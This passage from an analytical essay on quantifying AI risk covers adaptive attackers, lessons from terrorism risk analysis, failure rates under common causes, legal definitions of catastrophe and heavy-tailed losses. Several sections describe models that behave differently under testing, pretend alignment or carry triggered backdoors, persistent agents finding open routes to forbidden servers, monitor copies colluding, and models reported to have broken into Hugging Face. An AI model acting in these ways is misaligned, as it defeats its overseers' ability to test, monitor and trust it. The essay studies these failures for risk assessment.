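Another reply is that many decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion. It is worth buying if that chance is above one in 50,000, and every survey median mentioned here is far above that. Critics can answer that with stakes this large, almost any invented probability would justify almost any cheap precaution. The choice of estimate also matters when the precaution is expensive. If halving the risk costs $10 trillion, the safeguard is worth buying only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. The safety leaders' median is above that threshold, and the superforecasters'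 median is far below it.

Carlsmith defends numbers differently, arguing that they make a view clear enough for other people to find fault with it. Calling the risk "real" or "serious" commits the speaker to very little. A percentage can therefore be useful in an argument without being accurate, provided nobody later mistakes it for a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against a single figure for 2100. None of the people who replied to them explains how anyone would discover that 25% was wrong in time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker against the components of a shorter-term estimate. A developer can plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many its monitors catch. It can also measure what share of its agents' work the monitors cover and how often an agent exceeds its authority in ordinary use. Outsiders can repeat some of these measurements, and the results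 can reflect badly on the developer.

Anthropic's rating of "low" contains no number, but it rests on subjective judgement as much as a survey answer does, and it is harder to check. If the company gave a range for each factor and said which measurements would change it, the next report could show whether any of the ranges had narrowed. Some would be very wide. The range for harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, which currently has no rating, might cover several orders of magnitude.

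## Failure rates when the attacker or the model adapts

A developer can count how often its agent exceeds its authority in ordinary use and use that count to predict future failures, as long as the agent's use stays similar. The prediction becomes unreliable when someone tries to make the agent fail, because an attacker looks for the rare conditions in which it does. This is the main technical obstacle to putting accidents, attacks and misalignment on one probability scale.

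Qi and colleagues point out that if a failure happens by accident once in a million times, an attacker may still be able to trigger it every time. For example, an email agent might read ten million messages a year and leak a file whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. If one ordinary message in a million contains the phrase, the agent leaks ten files a year. An attacker who discovers the phrase and sends it to 50,000 customers causes 50,000 leaks, which is 5,000 times the yearly number expected from ordinary messages.

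The two situations lead to different mathematical problems. Let θ stand for the settings of a system and L(θ, x) for the loss when it receives input x. Someone who wants to reduce accidents chooses θ to minimize the average loss over D, the inputs that turn up in ordinary use. Someone defending against an attacker minimizes the largest loss over S, all the inputs the attacker could send:

accidents: min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D

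attacks: min over θ of max L(θ, x), with x anywhere in S.

Security researchers call the second problem a minimax game and judge a defence by its worst case, so one successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, however many others it stopped.

Worst-case analysis doesn't help a company choose between language models, because every model fails in the worst case. For a language model, S contains almost any text, and no finite set of safeguards can block every adversarial prompt. The analysis becomes useful if the analyst limits the attacker's resources, for example to a week's work or $10,000. FAR.AI's figures for the cost of a reliable jailbreak fit this approach.

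Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead teaches the attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, that chance rises to 99.8%. Touzet and colleagues therefore warn that treating attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual breach.

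Attacks can still be quantified. Insurers price burglary risk, and EPSS forecasts which software flaws attackers will exploit. These forecasts work because thousands of criminals act separately and their average behaviour changes fairly slowly. They are much less reliable for a single determined group, or when many attackers adopt a new technique at once.

A risk model therefore needs at least two failure rates for each safeguard. A filter might stop 95% of the harmful text that a model produces by accident but only 10% of what a skilled attacker tries to extract. Qi and colleagues recommend judging safeguards separately against accidents and attacks, since a team that thinks only about attackers may reject a cheap filter that would prevent most accidents. They acknowledge that some cases fall in between, such as users who provoke a chatbot for amusement.

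### The same dispute over terrorism

Terrorism analysts had this argument years earlier. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. It often calculated risk as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting damage. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended this approach. They considered expected damage a useful first indicator and saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

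Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already objected that the formula leaves out correlations between its three terms. For example, a port might have guards on duty half the time, with attacks succeeding 10% of the time when they are there and 90% when they are not. The average vulnerability is 50%, which is accurate if attackers strike at random. But if they wait for the guards to leave, 90% of their attacks succeed. Cox also argued that the resulting risks can't simply be added, that the scores don't show how best to spend a defence budget, and that the three inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

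A risk estimate can change the risk it measures. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. The attacker chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might pick whichever attack the defender ranks first, so even a random ranking would prove correct. Public ratings of AI jailbreaks could have either effect.

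Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

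B is about twice as easy as A for both groups, but it looks harder in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly been using A. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, their success rate will roughly double. Records of successful attacks on different AI models could mislead in the same way, because they partly reflect which attackers chose which model.

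### Two targets and an attacker who responds

An analyst can use game theory instead of assigning the attacker a fixed probability. In this approach, which Cox calls two-level optimization, the analyst works out how the attacker would respond to each of the defender's options, then picks the option with the least bad result.

In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan's target, which reduces deaths there to 100,000, or split it between both targets, which reduces deaths to 200,000 at either. The table shows expected deaths for three kinds of attacker. The first and third want only to succeed, as Brown and Cox assume, and the second is a variation on their example.

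| Defence | Attacker always picks B | Attacker sees the defences and wants the most deaths | Attacker can learn beforehand whether B would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst using fixed probabilities predicts an attack on B, because it is more likely to succeed, and recommends spending the whole budget on defending B. That is right for the first column. In the second, the attacker sees that B is well defended and switches to A, where a 30% chance of killing a million people gives 300,000 expected deaths. In the third, there is a 60% chance that the attacker finds B will work and uses it, and otherwise the attacker uses A. Splitting the budget is better in the second and third columns.

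The defender may not know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, choosing the option whose worst result across the plausible cases is least bad. Here the worst results are 612,000, 300,000 and 144,000, so the defender splits the budget. But if the attacker was always going to pick B, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 extra deaths.

Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider facts known only to the attacker, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the simple formula gives bad advice. A game-theoretic model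 also needs someone to specify what the attacker wants, sees and can find out.

A defender can also assign probabilities to the columns. If only the first two columns are possible, splitting the budget is better whenever the chance that the attacker responds to the defences is above 25%. If only the first and third are possible, the threshold is 62.5%. An analyst who can't estimate these chances precisely may still be able to tell whether they are above or below the threshold.

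Ezell also defended forecasting by citing a US military system for predicting international crises. Its developers aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that a naive model could come close to this target largely by predicting that each country's situation would stay the same, a method that misses every outbreak of conflict.

National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a committee set up at the request of Congress, took a position between the two sides. It found that the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes were based on extensive data and had passed empirical checks, but that nobody had tested the validity of its terrorism models. The committee accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but opposed multiplying the three, as the department's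 formula does, when they depend on each other. It suggested game theory, as well as Bayesian methods that update the probability of an attack as conditions and behaviour change. SaferAI's misuse models are open to the same criticism as the department's formula because they treat the number of attackers and their success rate as independent.

### Is a misaligned model more like an accident or an adversary?

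Some misalignment resembles an accident. If an agent misjudges its authority in one task in 10,000, regardless of who is watching, a developer can estimate the rate from a random sample of tasks. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

An agent that searches hard for ways to finish its task behaves more like an attacker, even if it isn't trying to harm anyone. Suppose one in a thousand routes to a forbidden server is open by mistake. An agent that tries one route at random will almost never get in, but one that tries 500 will get in 39% of the time. The failure rate therefore depends on the agent's persistence as well as the quality of the access controls, and a rate measured on one model will be too low for a more persistent successor.

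The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two ways this could happen. A model might, without any intent to deceive, learn good behaviour that holds only in situations like those in training. Or it might deliberately pretend to share its developers' aims until they can no longer stop it, a possibility for which there is some tentative evidence. In both cases, the tests sample behaviour that differs from behaviour in real use.

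Dung and Mai also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a "backdoor", meaning that they misbehave only when a prompt contains a specific trigger. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove the backdoor. Random tests would almost never include the trigger, so the measured failure rate would be near zero, even though anyone who knew the trigger could reliably make the model misbehave.

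Tests that find no harm rule out some explanations but not others. In the following example, an analyst considers three explanations, then runs 5,000 tests and sees no harm. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model never does harm | 89% | 98.8% |
| It does harm in one task in 1,000, in tests and in real use | 10% | 0.07% |
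| It does harm in one task in 1,000 in real use, but never in tests | 1% | 1.1% |

The clean tests lower the expected rate of harm in real use by a factor of about nine. But the third possibility is slightly more likely than before, and it accounts for 94% of the remaining risk, up from 9%. Another 5,000 clean tests would lower the risk only a little more. Anthropic's inference from clean results to low risk has the same limit. To reduce the third probability, the analyst needs different evidence, such as records of real use or an examination of the model's internal workings. Records of real use help only if the monitoring doesn't change how the model behaves.

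A misaligned model also differs from a human attacker in ways that matter for game theory. Criminals exist and most want money, but nobody knows whether a given model has a hidden strategy or what it would be trying to achieve. An analyst can still ask how well the safeguards would work if it had one. The National Research Council lists "red team" exercises, in which experts try to defeat the protective measures, as one substitute for missing historical data. In an AI company, a team could play the part of a misaligned model and record how often the safeguards stop it. This gives the probability that the safeguards fail if the model behaves like the team, but doesn't show how likely the model is to behave that way.

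### Safeguards and copies that fail together

Common-cause failures matter even when they are a small share of all failures. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time. The other failures occur 0.9% of the time for each safeguard and coincide by chance in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of uses. The joint failure rate is

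0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.108%,

nearly eleven times the rate for independent failures.

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness reduces the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%, whereas it would reduce the rate a hundredfold if failures were independent. With only two safeguards, cutting the shared portion of failures from a tenth to a hundredth reduces the rate to about 0.02%. Replacing a safeguard with a different kind, even a slightly less reliable one, can therefore be better than adding another of the same kind. Using different kinds matters more against attackers, since someone who discovers a shared weakness can exploit it every time.

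Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, to see how many causes of failure the methods might share. The three that are easiest to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. Two of these have people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and the third uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalizes from its safety training in a dangerous way.

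Dung and Mai's comparison identifies possible shared causes of failure, but it can't be used to estimate the "tenth" in the calculation above. Two methods may be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same occasions, and nobody has measured how often any of these conditions occurs. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and testing after training, which might fail for different reasons. But if a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a flaw in the model can affect both, and the copies might collude.

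Shared causes raise the average loss when they defeat several safeguards, but leave it unchanged when they strike several copies of one model, provided each company's loss stays the same. The insurer whose hundred clients all run the same agent would still expect ten claims a year if the agents might share a defect, but the actual number would be either about a hundred or none. Each company's loss may well grow, however, because companies that could normally turn to each other for help or replacement services would all be in trouble. Either way, an analyst who adds up expected annual losses will miss the danger of a hundred claims at once, while the risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick proposed will show it.

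#### Tools for modelling dependence

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly, with arrows from the cause to each safeguard. It can also be used to update the chance that one safeguard has failed after another fails. In the example with two safeguards, each normally has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.108%. Once the first has failed, the chance that the second has failed too is 0.108% divided by 1%, or about 10.8%, so a company should check the second safeguard immediately. However, someone has to think of the shared cause before they can add it to the network.

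A copula is a mathematical function that joins separate probability distributions by specifying how their values tend to occur together. An analyst can use one without knowing what causes the values to be related. For example, the analyst can estimate one distribution for losses from prompt injection and another for losses from misaligned agents, then link them with a copula. Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas for correlated failures across several AI agents, but warn that choosing the right one can be hard.

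The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. With the widely used Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.5, if one type of loss has its worst year in 100, there is about a 13% chance that the other does too. For the worst year in 10,000, the chance falls to about 2%. The Student t copula is another common choice, and with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance stays above 25% however extreme the year. A few years of ordinary losses would not be enough to determine which copula is right.

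### Rates, bounds and conditional probabilities

Analysts can estimate a rate, such as ten leaks a year, for random errors and for attacks by many unconnected criminals. For a determined attacker, a company may be able to justify only a bound, such as the most that one attack could cost. For a model that might be hiding its behaviour, analysts can use a red-team exercise to estimate the probability of failure if the model follows a stated strategy. They can convert this into an ordinary probability only by estimating how likely the model is to have that strategy.

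Accidents, attacks and sabotage by the model can all go into one calculation if the analyst keeps the ranges. Suppose a company's agent causes accidents that cost an average of $100,000 a year. The company can't estimate the chance of a determined attack, but its limits on transfers cap the damage at $5 million a year. Its red team finds that if the model attempted sabotage, the safeguards would fail 20% of the time, and a failure would cost $50 million. The expected loss from an attempt is therefore $10 million. The company puts the chance of an attempt in a given year between 0.01% and 1%, so the expected annual loss from sabotage is between $1,000 and $100,000.

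The expected annual loss is then between $101,000 and $5.2 million, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the determined attacker. Lowering the cap to $1 million would reduce the top of the range to $1.2 million, without anyone having to guess the attacker's intentions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) also favours ranges, and assigns risks to defined bands in line with an established method called probability bounds analysis.

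Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all use firm guarantees against some unacceptable events and probabilities for the rest. AI developers have trouble offering such guarantees because they can't fully explain how their models work. A limit on transfers is easier to guarantee than a model's good behaviour, as long as ordinary software enforces the limit and the agent can't change that software.

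## Measuring harm on one scale, from a data leak to extinction

An analyst can add the cost of accidents to the cost of sabotage when both fall on one company and are measured in dollars. Adding the harm from a leaked file to the harm from human extinction is harder. The usual candidates for a common unit are money, deaths, and the probability of crossing a threshold that counts as a catastrophe.

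Money is the easiest unit of harm to add up, but to include deaths, an analyst needs a price for each one. US regulators use somewhat more than $10 million, which economists derive from what people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or the extra wages they accept to slightly increase it. Things that nobody buys or sells, such as privacy or a fair election, have no obvious price. Measuring harm in money also counts a $10,000 loss as equally bad for a billionaire and for a family with no savings.

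Counting deaths avoids putting a price on a life and suits biological attacks. But a data leak scores zero, as does almost all cybercrime. Some of the worst outcomes could score zero too. Grey and Segerie classify a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential risk, and such a regime might not need to kill anyone.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, an expert only has to judge whether an event would exceed a threshold, without giving it a price or an exact death toll. But this measure leaves out every event below the threshold, and an event just above it counts the same as extinction. People also set the threshold at very different levels. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population,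 or roughly 800 million people affected, while California law sets it at just over 50 people. Two people who both estimate "a 1% chance of catastrophe" may therefore be thinking of events that differ in size by a factor of 16 million.

The chance that harm exceeds a given threshold is a single point on Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. An analyst who estimates it at several thresholds, such as 50, a million and a billion deaths, recovers the shape of the curve and loses much less information than with one threshold.

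### The company's loss and everyone's loss

Suppose an agent leaks customer files. The company spends $1 million on repairs, pays a $3 million fine and loses $4 million in profit when customers move to a competitor, for a total loss of $8 million. But the government receives the fine, and the competitor may earn much of the lost profit. If the customers lose $2 million in time and money, society's loss could be as low as $3 million.

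Suppose the agent disables a network that thousands of other firms use, and they lose $2 billion. If the company has only $50 million in assets, it can lose no more than that before it goes bankrupt, so its accounts would show only one-fortieth of the real loss.

Chin separates harms that fall only on the people involved in an activity from those that spill over to outsiders, but puts biological and chemical attacks in the first group. That is an odd classification for a loss estimate, because most victims would have no connection to the attacker or the developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also imposed a cost on an uninvolved company. An estimate of OpenAI's own losses would include that cost only if Hugging Face or somebody else made OpenAI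 pay.

### One definition of harm in California and New York

Legislators have already put misuse and loss of control on one scale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of the most heavily trained AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

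- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm is measured the same way whether a terrorist used the model or the model escaped, but the coverage is uneven. If a gang closely supervises an AI system while it hacks a bank, the attack seems to fall outside the definition because it had human oversight, even if it causes $2 billion in damage. A security flaw has no category of its own and counts only if it leads to one of the three kinds of conduct.

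The definition's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion also imply a rough exchange rate of $20 million per person. That is about twice what US regulators use for a death, although the definition counts a serious injury the same as a death. The law doesn't add the two kinds of harm together, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not qualify. One that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody would, even though it does $600 million less harm at that exchange rate.

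A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss. If it did, a scandal that harmed nobody could qualify as a catastrophe. The fall also partly reflects expected fines and lost customers, so an analyst who has already counted those would count them twice.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. Legislators then replaced it with California's definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), has the same limits, three kinds of conduct and exclusion for share prices as California's law. The main differences are in enforcement. New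 York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and will fine repeat offenders up to $3 million per violation instead of $1 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a federal draft bill used the same threshold in June 2026. Harvard researchers also adopted it to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, according to one of them in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A shared threshold makes estimates easier to compare, but it fixes only the severity of the harm. None of these laws specifies how probable a "material" risk has to be, so two developers could apply the same definition with probability cutoffs that differ by a factor of a thousand, and disagree about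 whether they have such a risk.

The reporting rules make that probability harder to estimate. Large events are too rare to count, so analysts need data on small events and near misses to estimate how often large ones happen. Arnold and Llerena found that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A California official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. In November 2026 a panel that California's governor had convened recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

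### Adding three rows

Suppose a government estimates the losses to everyone in its country from three sources of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Source of harm | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss | Yearly chance of an event above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | 200 | $50,000 | $10 million | Practically zero |
| Misuse | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million | 2% |
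| Misalignment | 0.000001 to 0.001 | $10 trillion | $10 million to $10 billion | 0.0001% to 0.1% |

The total expected loss is between $120 million and $10.11 billion. Misalignment accounts for 8% of the low figure and 99% of the high one. The ranking of the risks also depends on the probability of misalignment. At one in a million, misalignment ties with security flaws for last place, and above one in 100,000 it overtakes misuse.

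Better data on security flaws would hardly help, because that row has the least influence on the total even though it has the most evidence. If the government discovered that there were 400 events a year instead of 200, the total would rise by $10 million, which is 8% of the low estimate and 0.1% of the high one.

As with the success rate of prompt injections, using only the middle of the range would understate the expected loss. The midpoint between one in a million and one in a thousand, counting in factors of ten, is about one in 32,000, which gives an expected loss of $316 million. But if every factor of ten in the range is equally likely, the average probability is about one in 6,900, and the expected loss is $1.4 billion. Most of that loss comes from probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in a thousand.

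The ranking is different in the last column. Misuse is by far the most likely source of an event above $1 billion, at least 20 times as likely as misalignment, and the uncertainty about misalignment hardly changes the combined chance of such an event. If the threshold were $1 trillion, only misalignment would exceed it. So the government's biggest problem depends on the unit as well as the evidence. Because people can get the answer they prefer by choosing the unit, a good estimate should use more than one unit.

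### When the average has no limit

The example gives every misalignment event the same loss. In reality the losses would vary, and the calculation depends on how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose losses above $1 million occur once a year on average, and the yearly frequency of a loss above *x* dollars is

(1,000,000 / x)^α.

This is a Pareto distribution, a common model for *heavy-tailed* losses, in which very large events are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. With α = 1, a loss above $10 million occurs on average once in ten years, and a loss above $100 million once in a hundred years. A lower α makes large losses more frequent. The table shows the expected annual loss if an analyst counts every loss above a cap as equal to the cap.

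| α | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $10 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 1 | $7.9 million | $17 million | Infinite |
| 0.5 | $62 million | $6.3 billion | Infinite |

When α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. A loss ten times as large is at most ten times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds at least as much to the expected loss as the one before. The average of past losses therefore never converges. It may look stable for years, then jump when a loss occurs that is far larger than any before it.

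The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance alone can produce such a result when prior knowledge does not narrowly limit how large a disaster could be. If an uncertain quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a value ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 10²³. If analysts know the average but have to estimate the spread from ten observations, a standard Bayesian calculation raises that chance to about one in a million, because the true spread may be much wider than the spread in the sample. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

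If damage grows exponentially, so that each further step in the quantity multiplies the damage by the same factor, it rises faster than the probabilities fall, and the expected damage is infinite. Weitzman derived this kind of growth from people's aversion to risk, because each further loss hurts more the closer they are to losing everything. He called the result the "dismal theorem". If it holds, ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops being useful, because it would justify paying any price for a safeguard that reduces the risk even slightly.

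Weitzman wrote about the climate, but severe misalignment fits his description at least as well, because there are few observations and nobody can put a convincing limit on the damage. Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only with both fat tails and strong aversion to risk. A long list of frightening scenarios doesn't show that either condition holds.

Others reply that losses have a cap, because humanity can't lose more than everything it has. A cap makes the average loss finite, but the result then depends mostly on the cap chosen. In the bottom row of the table, raising the cap from $1 billion to $10 trillion multiplies the expected loss by about a hundred. For extinction, there is no agreement on what the cap should be.

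Insurers and banks often report the tail separately. One common measure is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, but this is infinite whenever the overall average is. Another advantage of the risk curve is that the frequency of exceeding a given loss is always finite. An analyst can estimate that a loss above $1 trillion happens once in 50,000 years without estimating how far above $1 trillion it would be.

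Some people refuse to let tiny probabilities dominate a decision, for example by treating any yearly chance below one in ten million as zero. Otherwise anyone could justify a demand for money by describing a terrible enough disaster. The cutoff should apply to the combined risk, because an analyst can divide a risk into as many scenarios as they like. A thousand scenarios with a yearly chance of one in a billion each would all round to zero, although together they have a chance of one in a million. The cutoff also doesn't justify ignoring the top of the misalignment range in the earlier example, which is one in a thousand per year, or about eight times an American's chance of dying in a road accident.

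### Putting a price on extinction

At $10 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times annual world output. Using this figure instead of $10 trillion would raise the estimate in the misalignment row to between $80 billion and $80 trillion a year. This 8,000-fold increase is larger than the thousandfold uncertainty about the probability.

The $80 quadrillion is hard to defend as a price. Regulators infer the value of a life from choices about small risks, such as whether to take a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay. Those choices don't show what people would pay to avoid certain death, either individually or as a species. Humanity could never raise $80 quadrillion anyway, since that is 700 years of its output.

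The figure also omits everyone who would have lived later. If humanity survived for another million years with today's roughly 130 million births a year, about 130 trillion more people would be born, some 16,000 for each person now alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that, for this reason, a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people. He thought the difference between those two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war that killed 99%.

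A common argument against counting future lives in the harm of extinction is that someone who is never born can't be harmed, so extinction is bad mainly for those who die. Economists also usually reduce the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 3%, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than one two-millionth of the same benefit today, which makes distant generations almost irrelevant. That rate is reasonable for money, which people can invest, but much harder to justify for lives, since a death doesn't become less bad by happening later.

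No measurement could settle this dispute, because it concerns what people should value. An analyst can keep it out of the estimate by reporting the yearly probability of extinction in its own row, without a dollar value, so that readers can see which part of the disagreement is about AI and which is about ethics. Deciding whether to spend money on reducing that probability still implies a dollar value. A government that spends $1 billion to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million is acting as if avoiding extinction is worth at least $1 quadrillion, and one that refuses is acting as if it is worth less.

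### Harm without a single event

All these units require an event to measure. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. A *decisive* risk involves an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superhuman system seizing control. An *accumulative* risk builds through many smaller harms, which weaken institutions and economies until a shock they could once have survived causes permanent collapse. Chin similarly separates sudden from gradual loss of control. Grey and Segerie's accumulative risks include mass unemployment, the erosion of shared knowledge and growing human dependence on AI.

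A threshold applied to each incident can miss harm that adds up across many smaller incidents. Suppose criminals use AI to commit 30,000 frauds a year, costing $100,000 each. The total is $3 billion a year, but each fraud is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. An earlier draft of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording might have covered a long campaign by one gang, though probably not thousands of frauds by unrelated criminals. The final law keeps only "single incident" and doesn't define it. If a hundred copies of one model fail because of the same defect, lawyers could dispute whether that is one incident or a hundred.

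The frauds would count toward a limit on total annual losses, and the expected annual loss already includes them. Neither measure would reflect a loss of resilience. Suppose a society has a 1% chance each year of a shock severe enough to threaten it, such as a long power failure, and a 99% chance of recovering if one happens. The yearly chance of permanent collapse is then one in 10,000. If 20 years of growing dependence on AI reduced the chance of recovery to 80%, the yearly chance of collapse would be one in 500, 20 times as high.

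AI might not have caused a single reportable incident during those 20 years. If the collapse came, it would be listed as a power failure. To represent the danger, an analyst has to model how the society's ability to recover changes over time and how it affects the severity of every scenario on the list. Parts of this ability can be measured, such as how long a hospital or a bank can operate with its AI systems switched off. Nobody has a good way to turn such measurements into the chance that a whole society recovers, and until someone does, an estimate built from separate incidents will probably be too low.

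## Combining all hazards in one assessment

Even with an agreed unit of harm, an assessor comparing data leaks, biological attacks and runaway agents in one table has to decide which hazards to include, how to estimate each one and how to combine the results. One research group built a workbook for this, another surveyed 272 experts, and a third proposed that insurance underwriters price written scenarios.

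### A workbook for a single AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* presents a method that the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research organization, took from nuclear power and aerospace. CARMA packaged the AI version as a spreadsheet for developers, testers and regulators.

The assessor starts from a taxonomy with four categories:

- capabilities, such as reasoning or acting autonomously
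- domain knowledge, such as biology or software engineering
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as its tools
- impact domains, meaning the parts of people's lives, society and nature that it could damage

These categories contain ten groups and about 60 narrower "aspects". For each aspect, the assessor imagines the highest level the system could plausibly reach, holds everything else constant, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers both competence and incompetence, because a system can do damage by succeeding at something nobody wanted or by failing at something people relied on. Because CARMA starts from the system, it can include a poisoned document, a terrorist's request and an agent that ignores orders in one assessment, while several of the security taxonomies start from the attacker and leave out misalignment.

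Next, the assessor maps each hazard as a causal pathway, working forward from the system to the harm or backward from the harm to its causes. CARMA lists ways harm can spread or grow along a pathway, such as small losses accumulating or many copies of a system making the same mistake. The assessor must record the evidence and assumptions behind each pathway, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

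The assessor then places each outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood applies to a stated period, such as one year or five. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, because CARMA considers a more precise figure misleading for events with no precedent. A fixed grid converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The table shows four of the likelihood bands.

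| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Risk level if likelihood is above 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
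| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The risk levels roughly follow the logarithm of expected deaths. Multiplying each cell's lowest likelihood by its lowest death toll gives between 0.01 and 0.4 expected deaths for cells at level 4, and between 5 and 350 for cells at level 6. This makes the grid much better than arbitrary ratings, but its levels still can't be added together, and neither can jailbreak ratings.

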